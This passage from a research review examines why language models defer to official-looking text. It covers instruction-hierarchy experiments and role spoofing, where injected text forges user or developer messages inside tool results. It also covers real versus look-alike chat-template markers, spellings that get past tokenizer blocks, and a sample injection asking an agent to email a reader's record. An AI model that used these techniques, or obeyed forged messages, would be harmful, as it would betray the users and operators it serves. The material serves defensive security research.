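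Relying on the source was sensible here because it was the only evidence available. But the preference was not very robust. Schuster and colleagues reversed it by repeating the less credible source's claim, even though repetition adds no evidence. Source labels are also easy to fake, since anyone who writes a web page can type the name of a government agency above a table.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the question from facts to instructions. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as answering in English and answering in French. In one set-up, the system message contained the requirement that should take priority, and the user's message contained the task and the rival requirement. In the other, a single user message contained the task and both requirements, and briefly attributed the requirements to sources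 of different standing: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority (for instance, 90 per cent of surveyed experts) and a minority.

To compare the set-ups, Geng and colleagues used a priority adherence ratio. If R1 is the share of replies that satisfy only the requirement that should win, and R2 is the share that satisfy only its rival, then

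PAR = R1 / (R1 + R2).

Replies that satisfy neither requirement do not count. A model that always follows the intended winner scores 100 per cent, and one that always follows the rival scores zero.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
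| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |

Every model in Geng and colleagues' table scores higher with the social framings than with the system and user roles, and they conclude that social standing influences models more than those roles do. But these are old models, and the two set-ups differ in more than framing. In the role set-up, the system's requirement always came first, in a separate message, while the user's requirement was next to the task. In the social set-up, both requirements were in one message, and their order alternated. The social set-up also explicitly gave one requirement a low-status source, such as an intern, which gives the model a reason to discount it. Nothing in the role set-up described the user as junior.

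The ratios look different against a baseline of 50 per cent. A model that ignored the framing would get this score, because Geng and colleagues gave each framed requirement the high-status source in half of the tests. GPT-4o-mini scored well above 50 per cent with all three framings. Qwen-7B scored only 54 per cent with the chief executive, so most of its rise from 14.4 per cent reflects how strongly it favoured the user's message in the other set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent with two of the framings. Taken at face value, it followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive. The evidence for an effect of rank or expertise therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini, while the claim of majority support moved all three models in the expected direction.

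### Position, role and label

Official text often comes first in a context, or in a message of its own, and this placement can determine whether a model follows it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (October 2026) separated placement from wording in *Position, Role or Label?*. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five incompatible instructions, such as different rules for naming the fields in a data file. They moved the instructions, with their text unchanged, between an operator's policy, a project's settings, a user's message, a tool result and a saved memory note. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most both with and without written-out reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million scored replies.

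When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that obeyed either. Putting the same instructions, word for word, in separate messages lowered that share to between 23 and 63 per cent, a drop of 20 to 61 points depending on the configuration. This could explain some of the difference between the two set-ups in Geng and colleagues' experiment, where the system's requirement also came first and in a separate message. However, Geng and colleagues report that order had little influence among their framed requirements, so its effect probably depends on the models and tasks.

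Laddha and colleagues also tested whether models comply more with an operator's policy when it is in the real system message than when it is in a user message under the same label. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, compliance with a policy that came first was lower in the system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points.

The placement of tool descriptions probably complicates this result. These models' chat templates put the descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy there sits beside them, while a policy in the user's message comes after them. In formatting tasks, which involved no such tools, the disadvantage disappeared in every configuration. The two gpt-oss models followed the policy 11 to 14 points more often in those tasks when it was in the real developer message. When the policy came last in the conversation, the same models followed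 it about 88 per cent of the time in the developer message, compared with 54 to 63 per cent as labelled text from the user. These models respond to the real role, but its effect depends on where the message is and what surrounds it.

The experiment does not show how much the label contributes, because the policy carried the same label in both places. Measuring that would require a third version, with the unlabeled policy in the user's message. Laddha and colleagues did test the effect of more realistic surroundings by placing each instruction inside text it would normally come with, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. In the gpt-oss models, a policy that came first then won 15 to 30 points less often than it had as a bare line. The Qwen models changed in both directions. Surrounding an instruction with a fuller official document can therefore weaken it, perhaps because the instruction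 is harder to pick out.

Labels that describe the status of information can also fail to change what a model does. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested this in August 2026 on one model, Claude Opus 5, with a small artificial task. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the only record of the item sometimes contained a wrong code. When the record arrived as a tool result, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials. When Bronder wrapped the record in ten extra fields, including one that marked it as unchecked, the model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24.

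The extra fields made the model abstain more often overall, but this wasn't useful. When the record was correct, the model gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12 without the fields. The experiment can't show which field was responsible because it had so few trials and added ten fields at once. The results also varied between runs. Four days later, the plain tool result misled the model in only 7 of 24 trials.

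In a later version of Bronder's task, the user's first message told the model to inspect two named records, one of which arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text in JSON. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the false claim was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. In the earlier version, the tool result had seemed to have an authority that ordinary text lacked, because the model never gave the wrong code when the same claim appeared in one of its own earlier messages.

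The plain text probably did so well because the user had asked the model to inspect both records as sources for the task, which gave it a reason to use either one, whatever its format. The model also had no independent way to check them. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable checking tool, and the model used it and answered correctly in all 144 conversations.

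## Text that impersonates a more trusted sender

In role spoofing, injected text imitates the end of one message and the start of another, so that a model may take the rest of a web page for a new message from the user or the developer. A request that is only presented as company policy is still recognisably part of the web page. Role spoofing relies on the model ranking users and developers above web pages, whereas many other attacks try to persuade the model to ignore that ranking.

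Suppose the page about the bridge contains a request to email the reader's borrowing record to an outside address. The page could include an argument for this, perhaps that an emergency suspends the library's normal rules. A model that has learned the instruction hierarchy should reject even a good argument. Alternatively, the request could be written to look like the reader's next message. A model that mistakes it for a real user message complies because it has learned that users outrank tools. Edelman and colleagues make this distinction between attacks that try to bypass the hierarchy and attacks that exploit it. Following the hierarchy more strictly should help against the argument, but it could leave the imitation just as effective or make it more so.

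*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, groups attacks that imitate a text's source into a separate family. The family includes role labels typed in plain words, markup that presents a passage as system data, forged user messages and counterfeit tool results. A counterfeit tool result, such as a fake error message, can get a model to act on a false fact without claiming a higher rank than the real tool output around it, so ranking the roles correctly does not protect against it.

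An attack can also combine impersonation with an argument for ranking instructions differently. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which describes a dataset for training models on the instruction hierarchy, includes an example disguised as a log of system instructions. Each instruction has a priority number, and an added rule says that higher numbers win. The log format makes the text look as if it came from the developer, and under the new rule a forged entry can outrank the genuine system message.

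### Injected and genuine requests

Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model does what the attacker wanted. This rate alone can't show how well an impersonation worked. If a model won't forward a security code to a stranger, it may have recognised that the request came from a web page, or it may refuse the same request from its own user. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured compliance in both situations and divided one rate by the other:

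ratio = C(injected) / C(genuine).

C(injected) is the share of tasks the model carries out when the request comes from a forged user message inside a tool result, and C(genuine) is the share when it comes from the real user. If the ratio of C(injected) to C(genuine) is near 100 per cent, the model complies with forged messages about as often as with real ones.

In results from October 2026, they applied this measure to AgentDojo, a test environment where an agent works on simulated tasks and encounters text planted to divert it. For each model, they randomly drew more than a hundred pairs, each with a user's task and an attacker's task, from AgentDojo's workspace section. In the control runs, the user asked for the first task and, once it was finished, for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task, and a tool result imitated the next part of the conversation,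 with a reply from the model and a new request from the user. The tokenizer turned every forged marker into ordinary text.

| Model | Real user asks | Forged user message asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
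| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

GPT-5.4 complied with the forged user 47.8 per cent of the time and with the real user 49.8 per cent of the time, so the forged user had about 96 per cent of the real user's influence. This ratio can rank models differently from the attack's success rate. Claude Opus 5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 5 by success rate, at 29.7 per cent against 43.2 per cent. But Opus 5 did few of these tasks for anyone, and it did them as often for the forged user as for the real one, while Sonnet 5 complied with the forged user about a third less often than with the real one.

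A ratio can exceed 100 per cent because the two rates come from separate runs, and the forged request can succeed more often than the user's. For Opus 5 the rates differ by only 1.1 points, which Edelman and colleagues consider within the margin of error. They doubt that the model follows forged messages more often than its user's. Dividing by a low rate also magnifies noise, since 1.1 points adds nearly 4 points to the ratio for Opus 5 but would add only about 2 for GPT-5.4.

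A high ratio doesn't prove that the imitation persuaded the model. A model that obeyed every instruction in a tool result, whether or not the instruction imitated a trusted sender, would also score about 100 per cent. Ruling this out requires a third condition, in which the tool result contains the same request in plain text. The ratio also measures only behaviour, so to find out whether a model has mistaken the sender, researchers ask it who wrote a passage or use role probes like those of Ye and colleagues.

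### Requests that would be fine from the user

Many of AgentDojo's attack tasks are visibly malicious, so a model can resist them by recognizing that the request is harmful, without working out who sent it. Edelman and colleagues largely removed this clue in a second testbed by drawing the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of 24, which covered bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. In one task, the agent reads the latest email and either forwards it or flags its sender, depending on who wrote it. Every task ended in one specific tool call, so the researchers could see whether the agent had followed the user or the attacker.

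Without an attack, every model decided correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, so adjusting the raw success rates for baseline accuracy would change them little. The forged messages succeeded in every case against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in 98.8 per cent of cases against Claude Sonnet 5, and in 98.5 per cent against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The success rate was much lower only against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5 per cent.

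Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the highest ratios on AgentDojo, while Opus 4.8, which had the lowest, did not resist at all here. Neither model's resistance carried over from one test to the other. Suspicious content may have helped Opus 4.8 on AgentDojo, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the second pool also included tasks that look harmful in a tool result, such as wiring money to an outside account. The testbed is artificial. Its conversations are short, and Claude Opus 5 wrote its environments, tools and tasks. The percentages show that models can fail to tell a forged user from a real one, but they don't estimate how often an attack would succeed in a real product.

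### Unfiltered tool output

In the main tests, the attacker's text entered the tool result exactly as written, but many tools alter text before returning it. Software that puts a web page into JSON, for example, has to escape each line break as `\n`, so a forged message no longer begins on its own line. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, which has a similar effect, so the ratios above are not comparable with other published AgentDojo results.

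Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with escaping on two models, which weakened the attack and in one case stopped it. GPT-5.4's ratio was 87 per cent with YAML and 83 per cent with JSON, down from 96 per cent without escaping. Opus 5 resisted the attack with YAML but had a ratio of 84 per cent with JSON. The three ratios with escaping have 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly eight to ten points either way.

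An attacker usually can't choose the format of a tool's results, so the failure against Opus 5 with YAML matters for products that use YAML. The JSON results are more troubling because GPT-5.4 acted on a forged user message inside a JSON string, although the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives such text no authority by default.

Edelman and colleagues argue that a model should not need the escaping, because the genuine special tokens already show where the tool result ends. That assumption is reasonable for testing whether models can tell who is speaking, but the escaped results better indicate the risk in products that escape their tool output. They also found a fault in AgentDojo's default software that let them construct attacks that succeeded before the agent had done anything, for more than 60 per cent of task pairs. They left such attacks out of their own tests, but the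 fault is a reason for caution about success rates from the default set-up.

### Forged messages compared with plain text

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared requests in forged messages with the same requests in plain text. They tested six open models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool response. Forging messages in each model's own chat template raised the attack's average success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo and from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent on InjecAgent.

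The effect varied widely. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.3 to 51.4 per cent. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 rose from zero to 57.3 per cent, but Grok-2 rose only from 16.5 to 17.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template marks the boundaries between messages only lightly, so imitating it adds little authority. The forged messages also tended to displace the user's request. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5 per cent of users' tasks when the injection was in plain text but only 35.0 per cent when it was in a forged message.

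Another version of the attack combined impersonation with persuasion. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write seven-turn dialogues in which a user gradually gets an assistant to agree to the attacker's request. Averaged across the two benchmarks, these dialogues succeeded in 13.8 per cent of cases when written in plain text and 45.6 per cent when written in the model's own message format, which made them look like earlier turns in the conversation.

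Chang and colleagues did not know the templates of the closed models they tested, so they used templates from open models. On InjecAgent, Gemma-3's template raised the success rate against Grok-3 from 2.3 to 50.9 per cent. But on AgentDojo, five of the seven borrowed templates worked less well than plain text against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other two added only about 2 points. Among the open models, a borrowed template generally worked better the more it resembled the target's own. An unfamiliar format can also make a model less likely to comply. On InjecAgent, Llama-4-Maverick complied less with each of the six borrowed templates than with plain text.

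Chang and colleagues tested simple defences such as putting boundaries around tool output, repeating the user's instruction and warning the model in advance. With any of these in place, forged messages still succeeded more often against Qwen3-235B and Grok-3 than plain injections did with no defence.

These experiments have no genuine-user baseline, so they can't give a ratio like Edelman and colleagues'. The low rate of 14.2 per cent for gpt-oss-120b on InjecAgent might mean that the model detected the forgery, or that it would have refused most of the requests whoever sent them. It is also unclear how much of the effect on open models came from the text's appearance, because common serving software turns typed markers into genuine special tokens, and these models may have received those instead of imitations.

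### Real markers and look-alikes

Zhan and colleagues (September 2026) separated the two by sending identical text to a model with the forged markers encoded either as real special tokens or as ordinary ones. Ordinary encoding makes the text between 7 and 33 tokens longer, and the extra length alone could affect the model. They therefore added the same number of tokens elsewhere in the version with real markers by splitting ordinary words. Splitting the words lowered the attack's success rate by at most 1.7 points. The table gives success rates on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted a directly harmful action.

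| Model | Real markers | Look-alike markers | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Three of the four models were much easier to fool with real markers than with look-alikes. Across the first set of cases and a second set in which the attacker wanted to steal data, the difference for these three ranged from 39 to 66 points. In Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, look-alikes did worse than role labels in plain words, so copying the markup helped the attacker only if the tokenizer turned the copy into real markers.

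Unlike the other models, Qwen3-8B could recognise an imitated message from its text. Capitalising one letter of each look-alike cut the success rate by 39 points in Qwen3-8B but made much less difference in the others. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed Qwen3-8B's written-out reasoning, success with look-alikes fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, while success with real markers rose slightly. They infer that a real marker makes the model treat what follows as a new turn without further reasoning, whereas with a look-alike the model has to work this out from the text.

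Most of a marker's effect comes from the vector the model has learned for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each real marker's vector with the vector of the most similar ordinary token left the attack at full strength, at 98.4 per cent. Attackers can use this similarity to get around a tokenizer that blocks real markers. Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 alternative spellings for each model, and the best came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the unblocked attack. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors were close to those of the real markers. The imitation that works best on a model may therefore not be the one that looks most convincing to a person.

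These results are compatible with Edelman and colleagues' finding that look-alikes are enough to fool GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, because the two studies measured different things. Zhan and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is without real markers, while Edelman and colleagues measured how close the weakened attack comes to the user's own influence. An attack can lose much of its effect and still come close to that influence. Zhan and colleagues also used one fixed block per model that posed as a system message, whereas Edelman and colleagues imitated the content of the conversation as well as its markers. Newer models may also be better at inferring a change of speaker from text, as Qwen3-8B did in its reasoning, which would make them more vulnerable to a good imitation. Outsiders can't test this directly on closed models, because the public interfaces accept text rather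 than token numbers.

Zhan and colleagues found that real markers kept an advantage in AgentDojo's longer tasks. The advantage was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 8.1 and 18.0 in the InjecAgent cases above.

### Low success rates on newer models

Developers' own figures are much more reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports on the model's safety tests, includes results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that worked well across models, taken from a red-teaming competition in which participants tried to get frontier models to leak private data, destroy files or make unintended payments. The figures below are the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

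| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a figure of 2.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The comparison does not include the current flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

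Claude Opus 5 did best on this benchmark, yet it obeyed forged users about as often as real ones in Edelman and colleagues' tests. The results differ partly because the benchmark does not measure how often a model carries out the same requests for a real user. Suppose a model carries out 2 per cent of a set of harmful requests when they are injected. If it would carry out 80 per cent for its user, the ratio of injected to genuine compliance is 2.5 per cent, and the model is refusing because of who sent the requests. If it would carry out only 2 per cent for its user as well, the ratio is 100 per cent, and it is refusing because of what the requests ask for. Anthropic's figure also combines all methods of attack, so it does not show how well forged messages worked. A low rate is good evidence that these attacks seldom cause harm, but it does not show that the model can recognise an impostor.

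Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its other tests support this. Claude Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, but when Anthropic tested it without safeguards in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each, 29.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and 71 scenarios had at least one success. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the benchmark, but only 0.93 per cent of browser attacks on it succeeded. For Opus 5, 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one success.

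The number of attempts affects an attacker's success as much as the setting does. In 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models succeeded in only 0.56 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5, but with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 13 of them. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card. Without safeguards, attacks in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt.

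The Decoder's report that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software is based largely on another result, that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran those tests with extra safeguards that check tool results for injected instructions and block dangerous actions. These safeguards protect the user even when the model itself would have obeyed those instructions.

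## How training makes appearance a signal of authority

A common explanation for why models obey text because it looks official is that they learn to use its appearance as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training data but not always elsewhere. Developers don't intend to teach this. In ordinary documents, a text's form helps to predict what comes next, and what follows a policy or a settings file usually conforms to it. In chat training, each role has its own typical style and place in the conversation, so a message's appearance identifies its sender about as well as its label does. The training objective doesn't favour the label, so a model may learn whichever cue is easier. Experiments support the claims about chat training fairly well, but the claim about policies and settings files is still largely conjecture.

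### What ordinary documents teach

During pretraining, a model predicts better if it recognises what kind of document it is reading. *Beyond the English Web* (2021), a paper on sorting web pages by genre, describes genre as one of the most important predictors of how language varies. Genre also carries information that topic does not. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The overlap between the two sets of labels was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 means a page's topic reveals nothing about its format. Small classifiers learned to assign the formats, so a far larger language model can presumably recognise them too.

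In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) treated a model as inferring a hidden concept that runs through a whole document. They trained small models on artificial documents of this kind, and the models could learn tasks from examples in the context. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models also infer what sort of author probably produced a text, and that this inference shapes what they write next.

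Models use visible structure to predict text. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) deleted headings and similar lines and found that the prose that followed became harder for five base models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, to predict. Changing only the notation of these lines made no measurable difference, so the models were relying on the announcement that a new part begins, whatever symbols marked it. This fits the earlier evidence that resembling a policy matters more than having a policy's exact syntax. But chapter titles don't give instructions, so this result doesn't show that models defer to text because of its structure.

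Models are also trained on different amounts of this structure. By Freeburg's count, 89 per cent of fixed-length stretches of C4, a widely used web corpus, contain no structural markup, compared with 15 per cent in a collection of PDFs that a vision model converted to text. C4's makers kept only lines that ended in punctuation, which removed most headings. What a model learns about official formatting probably depends on such choices.

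Pretraining also seems to link instructions with text that carries them out. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) fine-tuned models on answers alone, and they still learned to follow instructions, so the link must have been largely in place before fine-tuning. More generally, later parts of a document often repeat the pattern of earlier parts. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) removed such parallel passages from the training data, and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters became significantly worse at learning from examples in the context.

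These studies do not test whether a sign of reliability makes a model rely on a text more. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing this. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that gave famous people aliases, together with questions and answers about those aliases. Each statement contained one of two random six-character strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements without any questions, and tests showed that it relied more on those containing the previously reliable string. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the model had learned which one to trust from ordinary next-token training.

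The effect was small, and in one test the model did even better with a string it had never seen. The experiment was also about facts a model learns during training, whereas deference to format involves instructions in the context.

This explanation relies on the untested assumption that conforming text follows official-looking instructions more often than plain ones. There is some reason to doubt this, because a policy clause on a web page is usually followed by the next clause rather than by an account of somebody obeying it. Conformity is visible mainly in documents that contain both a rule and its result, such as a tutorial that prints a settings file and then the program's output. One could test the assumption directly by giving a base model the same instruction in both forms and comparing how much probability it assigns to a conforming continuation.

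### How each role looks in chat training

Chat training introduces role labels, but the text in each role also differs in other ways. Ye and colleagues describe labels and style as perfectly correlated in labelled conversations, where users' messages look like questions and a model's reasoning looks like analysis. They wanted to build role probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to a piece of text. A probe trained on real conversations could have learned to recognise style alone, so they placed identical web text under every label.

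Text from operators, the companies that build products on a model, also has a typical look. The system prompt in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a coding assistant, uses XML tags to separate sections on tools, code style, testing and other matters. According to the paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend such tags for complex prompts. If the system prompts in chat training follow this advice, tags become evidence that a text is a system prompt.

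Assistants also acquire a visible style in training. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the words in models' answers with a placeholder and kept only Markdown elements such as headings and bullets. From these alone, a classifier identified which model wrote an answer 77.7 per cent of the time for instruction-tuned models but only 38.5 per cent of the time for base models, so much of the distinctive formatting comes from post-training. The classifier compared models only with one another, but formatting this regular probably also distinguishes assistants from users.

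A message's position is another clue, since the system message normally comes first and a tool result follows a request for it. None of these clues is perfect. When a user pastes in JSON or a formal letter, for example, the style is misleading but the label still identifies the sender. Training would favor relying on the label if such messages were common and mistaking the sender led to wrong replies.

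### Why training does not single out the label

Edelman and colleagues make this argument precise with the two-layer network they constructed. In simplified form, the network decides whether a user or a tool spoke last by computing

score = (1 − w) × C + w × r.

A positive score means the user and a negative score means a tool. C is the evidence from content. To compute it, the network takes the logarithm of how many times more likely a user is to write each word than a tool is, then averages these values over nearby words. The label value r is +1 if the network finds the role word "user" and −1 if it finds "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between content and label.

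Another setting, η, determines how much an imitation marker counts when the network searches for the role word. If η is 0, only genuine special tokens count. If η is 1, the network uses the latest role word after either kind of marker, including a marker that an attacker typed.

If the training data contain no typed imitations of the markers, training can't correct a value of η that lets such imitations fool the network. In such data, η always multiplies zero, so its value doesn't change the network's internal computations, predictions or error.

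If the content of a message nearly always matches its label, a network that reads only content gives nearly the same answers as one that reads only labels. Edelman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that reading content gives a wrong answer falls exponentially with the effective number of words the network averages over. They don't prove that training leads to any particular weights, so their result explains why a network can keep relying on content, but not why it would rely on content rather than labels. To explain that, Freeburg cites research on shortcut learning, which found that models favour features that predict reliably and are easy to extract, even if those features are not especially common.

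### An illustration with odds

A small calculation shows how a model could read the label and still be fooled. The numbers are invented, and a model need not compute anything like them explicitly. Suppose a passage inside a web page looks like an operator's policy, and the model has to estimate whether the operator wrote it. Before looking at the passage, it puts the odds at 1 to 9. The official format is 20 times likelier in text from the operator than in other text. The label "tool" counts against the operator by 50 to 1 if the model makes full use of it. By Bayes' rule, the model multiplies the odds:

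1/9 × 20 × 1/50 ≈ 0.044, which is a probability of about 4 per cent.

If the model underuses the label, so that it counts against the operator by only 2 to 1, the result is

1/9 × 20 × 1/2 ≈ 1.11, which is a probability of about 53 per cent.

Comparing these figures with those for the same request in plain wording shows the effect of format. The table is based on the assumption that plain wording is not evidence either way.

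| | Label fully used | Label underused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.2% | 5% |
| Official format | 4% | 53% |
| Rise | 4 points | 47 points |

The format is equally strong evidence in both columns, but it makes far more difference when the model underuses the label. To bring the probability to one half, the format would have to favour the operator by 450 to 1 if the model uses the label fully, but only by 18 to 1 if the model underuses it.

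A model might underuse the label because style alone gives the right answer in almost every training example, so the label would correct few errors. The figure of 20 to 1 can also mislead, because a model would learn it from conversations in which nobody was imitating an operator. The author of a web page can easily copy the format, so it is much weaker evidence there.

Some evidence suggests that models combine cues in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 examples of a persona's answers into the context of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far the model adopted the persona. They also pushed the model towards or away from the persona by altering its activations. They treated both influences as adding to the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the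 odds. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

As examples accumulated, the model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then quickly around a probability of one half, and then levelled off. Near one half, a little extra evidence makes a large difference. The experiment used repeated examples as evidence, not official formatting, so it supports the form of the calculation but not the particular odds.

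Conversations in two languages provide further evidence that models underuse role labels. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. This extra difference between the roles should hardly matter to a model that makes full use of the labels. The average gain was only 3 percentage points. Relative to each model's compliance in a single language, it ranged from under 1 per cent in the GPT models to about 16 per cent in the Mistral family, so the models that followed the hierarchy less well relied more on the extra cue.

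### Shortcuts in fine-tuned models

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn when trained to tell roles apart. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on harmless examples, because a model that sees attacks in training can pass a test by recognising attacks instead of telling roles apart. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user message was text that could be either material for the task or a separate request. For instance, the task might be to classify a question by whether its answer would be a fact, an opinion or something hypothetical. If the user message was a question about what would happen if humans could live forever, the model had to classify the question instead of answering it.

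The researchers used about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. They then tested the model as a password checker, using attacks that players had written for two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. The table shows the share of attacks that the model resisted.

| Attacks | Before training | After training | With swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarising | 10% | 90% | 94% |
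| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The model was using the type of task to decide which text to obey, although its improvement after training seemed to show that it had learned to separate the roles. It still failed against some easy attacks, including one in which the user asked for a grammar check of the phrase that grants access. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that system messages had set in training. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. A model that used the roles should have changed its answers, since the text it had treated as an instruction now came from the user, but this model's answers stayed largely the same.

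Adding training examples with swapped contents made this cue useless and made the model more resistant to every set of attacks, as the last column of the table shows. But the model still relied on another shortcut. Wang and colleagues inserted general sentences, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, before the main instruction in the system message. In a test where the model had to answer yes or no and the user tried to make it begin with a different word, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent after the first few insertions. Similar sentences placed after the main instruction reduced accuracy much less.

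The inserted sentences were themselves instructions, so they might have distracted the model. To rule this out, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead, and in another test changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. In both cases, the model followed the system's instruction less reliably as the instruction's distance from the start increased. The model had apparently learned to treat the first text as privileged and everything after it, including the rest of the system message, as equal.

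Training on examples with such insertions reduced the problem, as did fine-tuning with a gap in the position numbers between the roles. Wang and colleagues expect that patching one shortcut at a time would only expose others. They guess that pretrained models already have strong mechanisms for marking the start of a text but weaker ones for role markers, which are rare in pretraining, though they did not test this.

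Other work also finds that position matters, but it doesn't always favour the start. Using role probes, Ye and colleagues found that the further text is from the beginning, the less models represent it as system text, and that inserting extra system tags made no difference. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in separate messages, the later one took precedence in 16 of their 26 configurations. Training may therefore make position matter in different ways in different models.

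Sentence structure can become a shortcut too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, giving each subject area its own sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94 per cent on familiar pairings of structure and subject, but 40 per cent when the facts appeared in another subject area's structure. The models also gave the expected answer about as often when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. This experiment concerned facts, not authority, but it shows form overriding meaning after training in which the two always agreed.

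### A toy model trained in three stages

Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch to follow the same process from the beginning. The conversations consist of meaningless tokens, but users and tools draw them from different distributions, so each has a recognisable style. The assistant has to write in one style after a user's message and in another after a tool's message, so its predictions show which of the two it treats as the last speaker.

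During pretraining, 90 per cent of the conversations had no labels or boundaries between messages. The other 10 per cent had role words and boundary markers written in ordinary tokens rather than special ones, as a transcript on a web page might. The network learned to predict every token.

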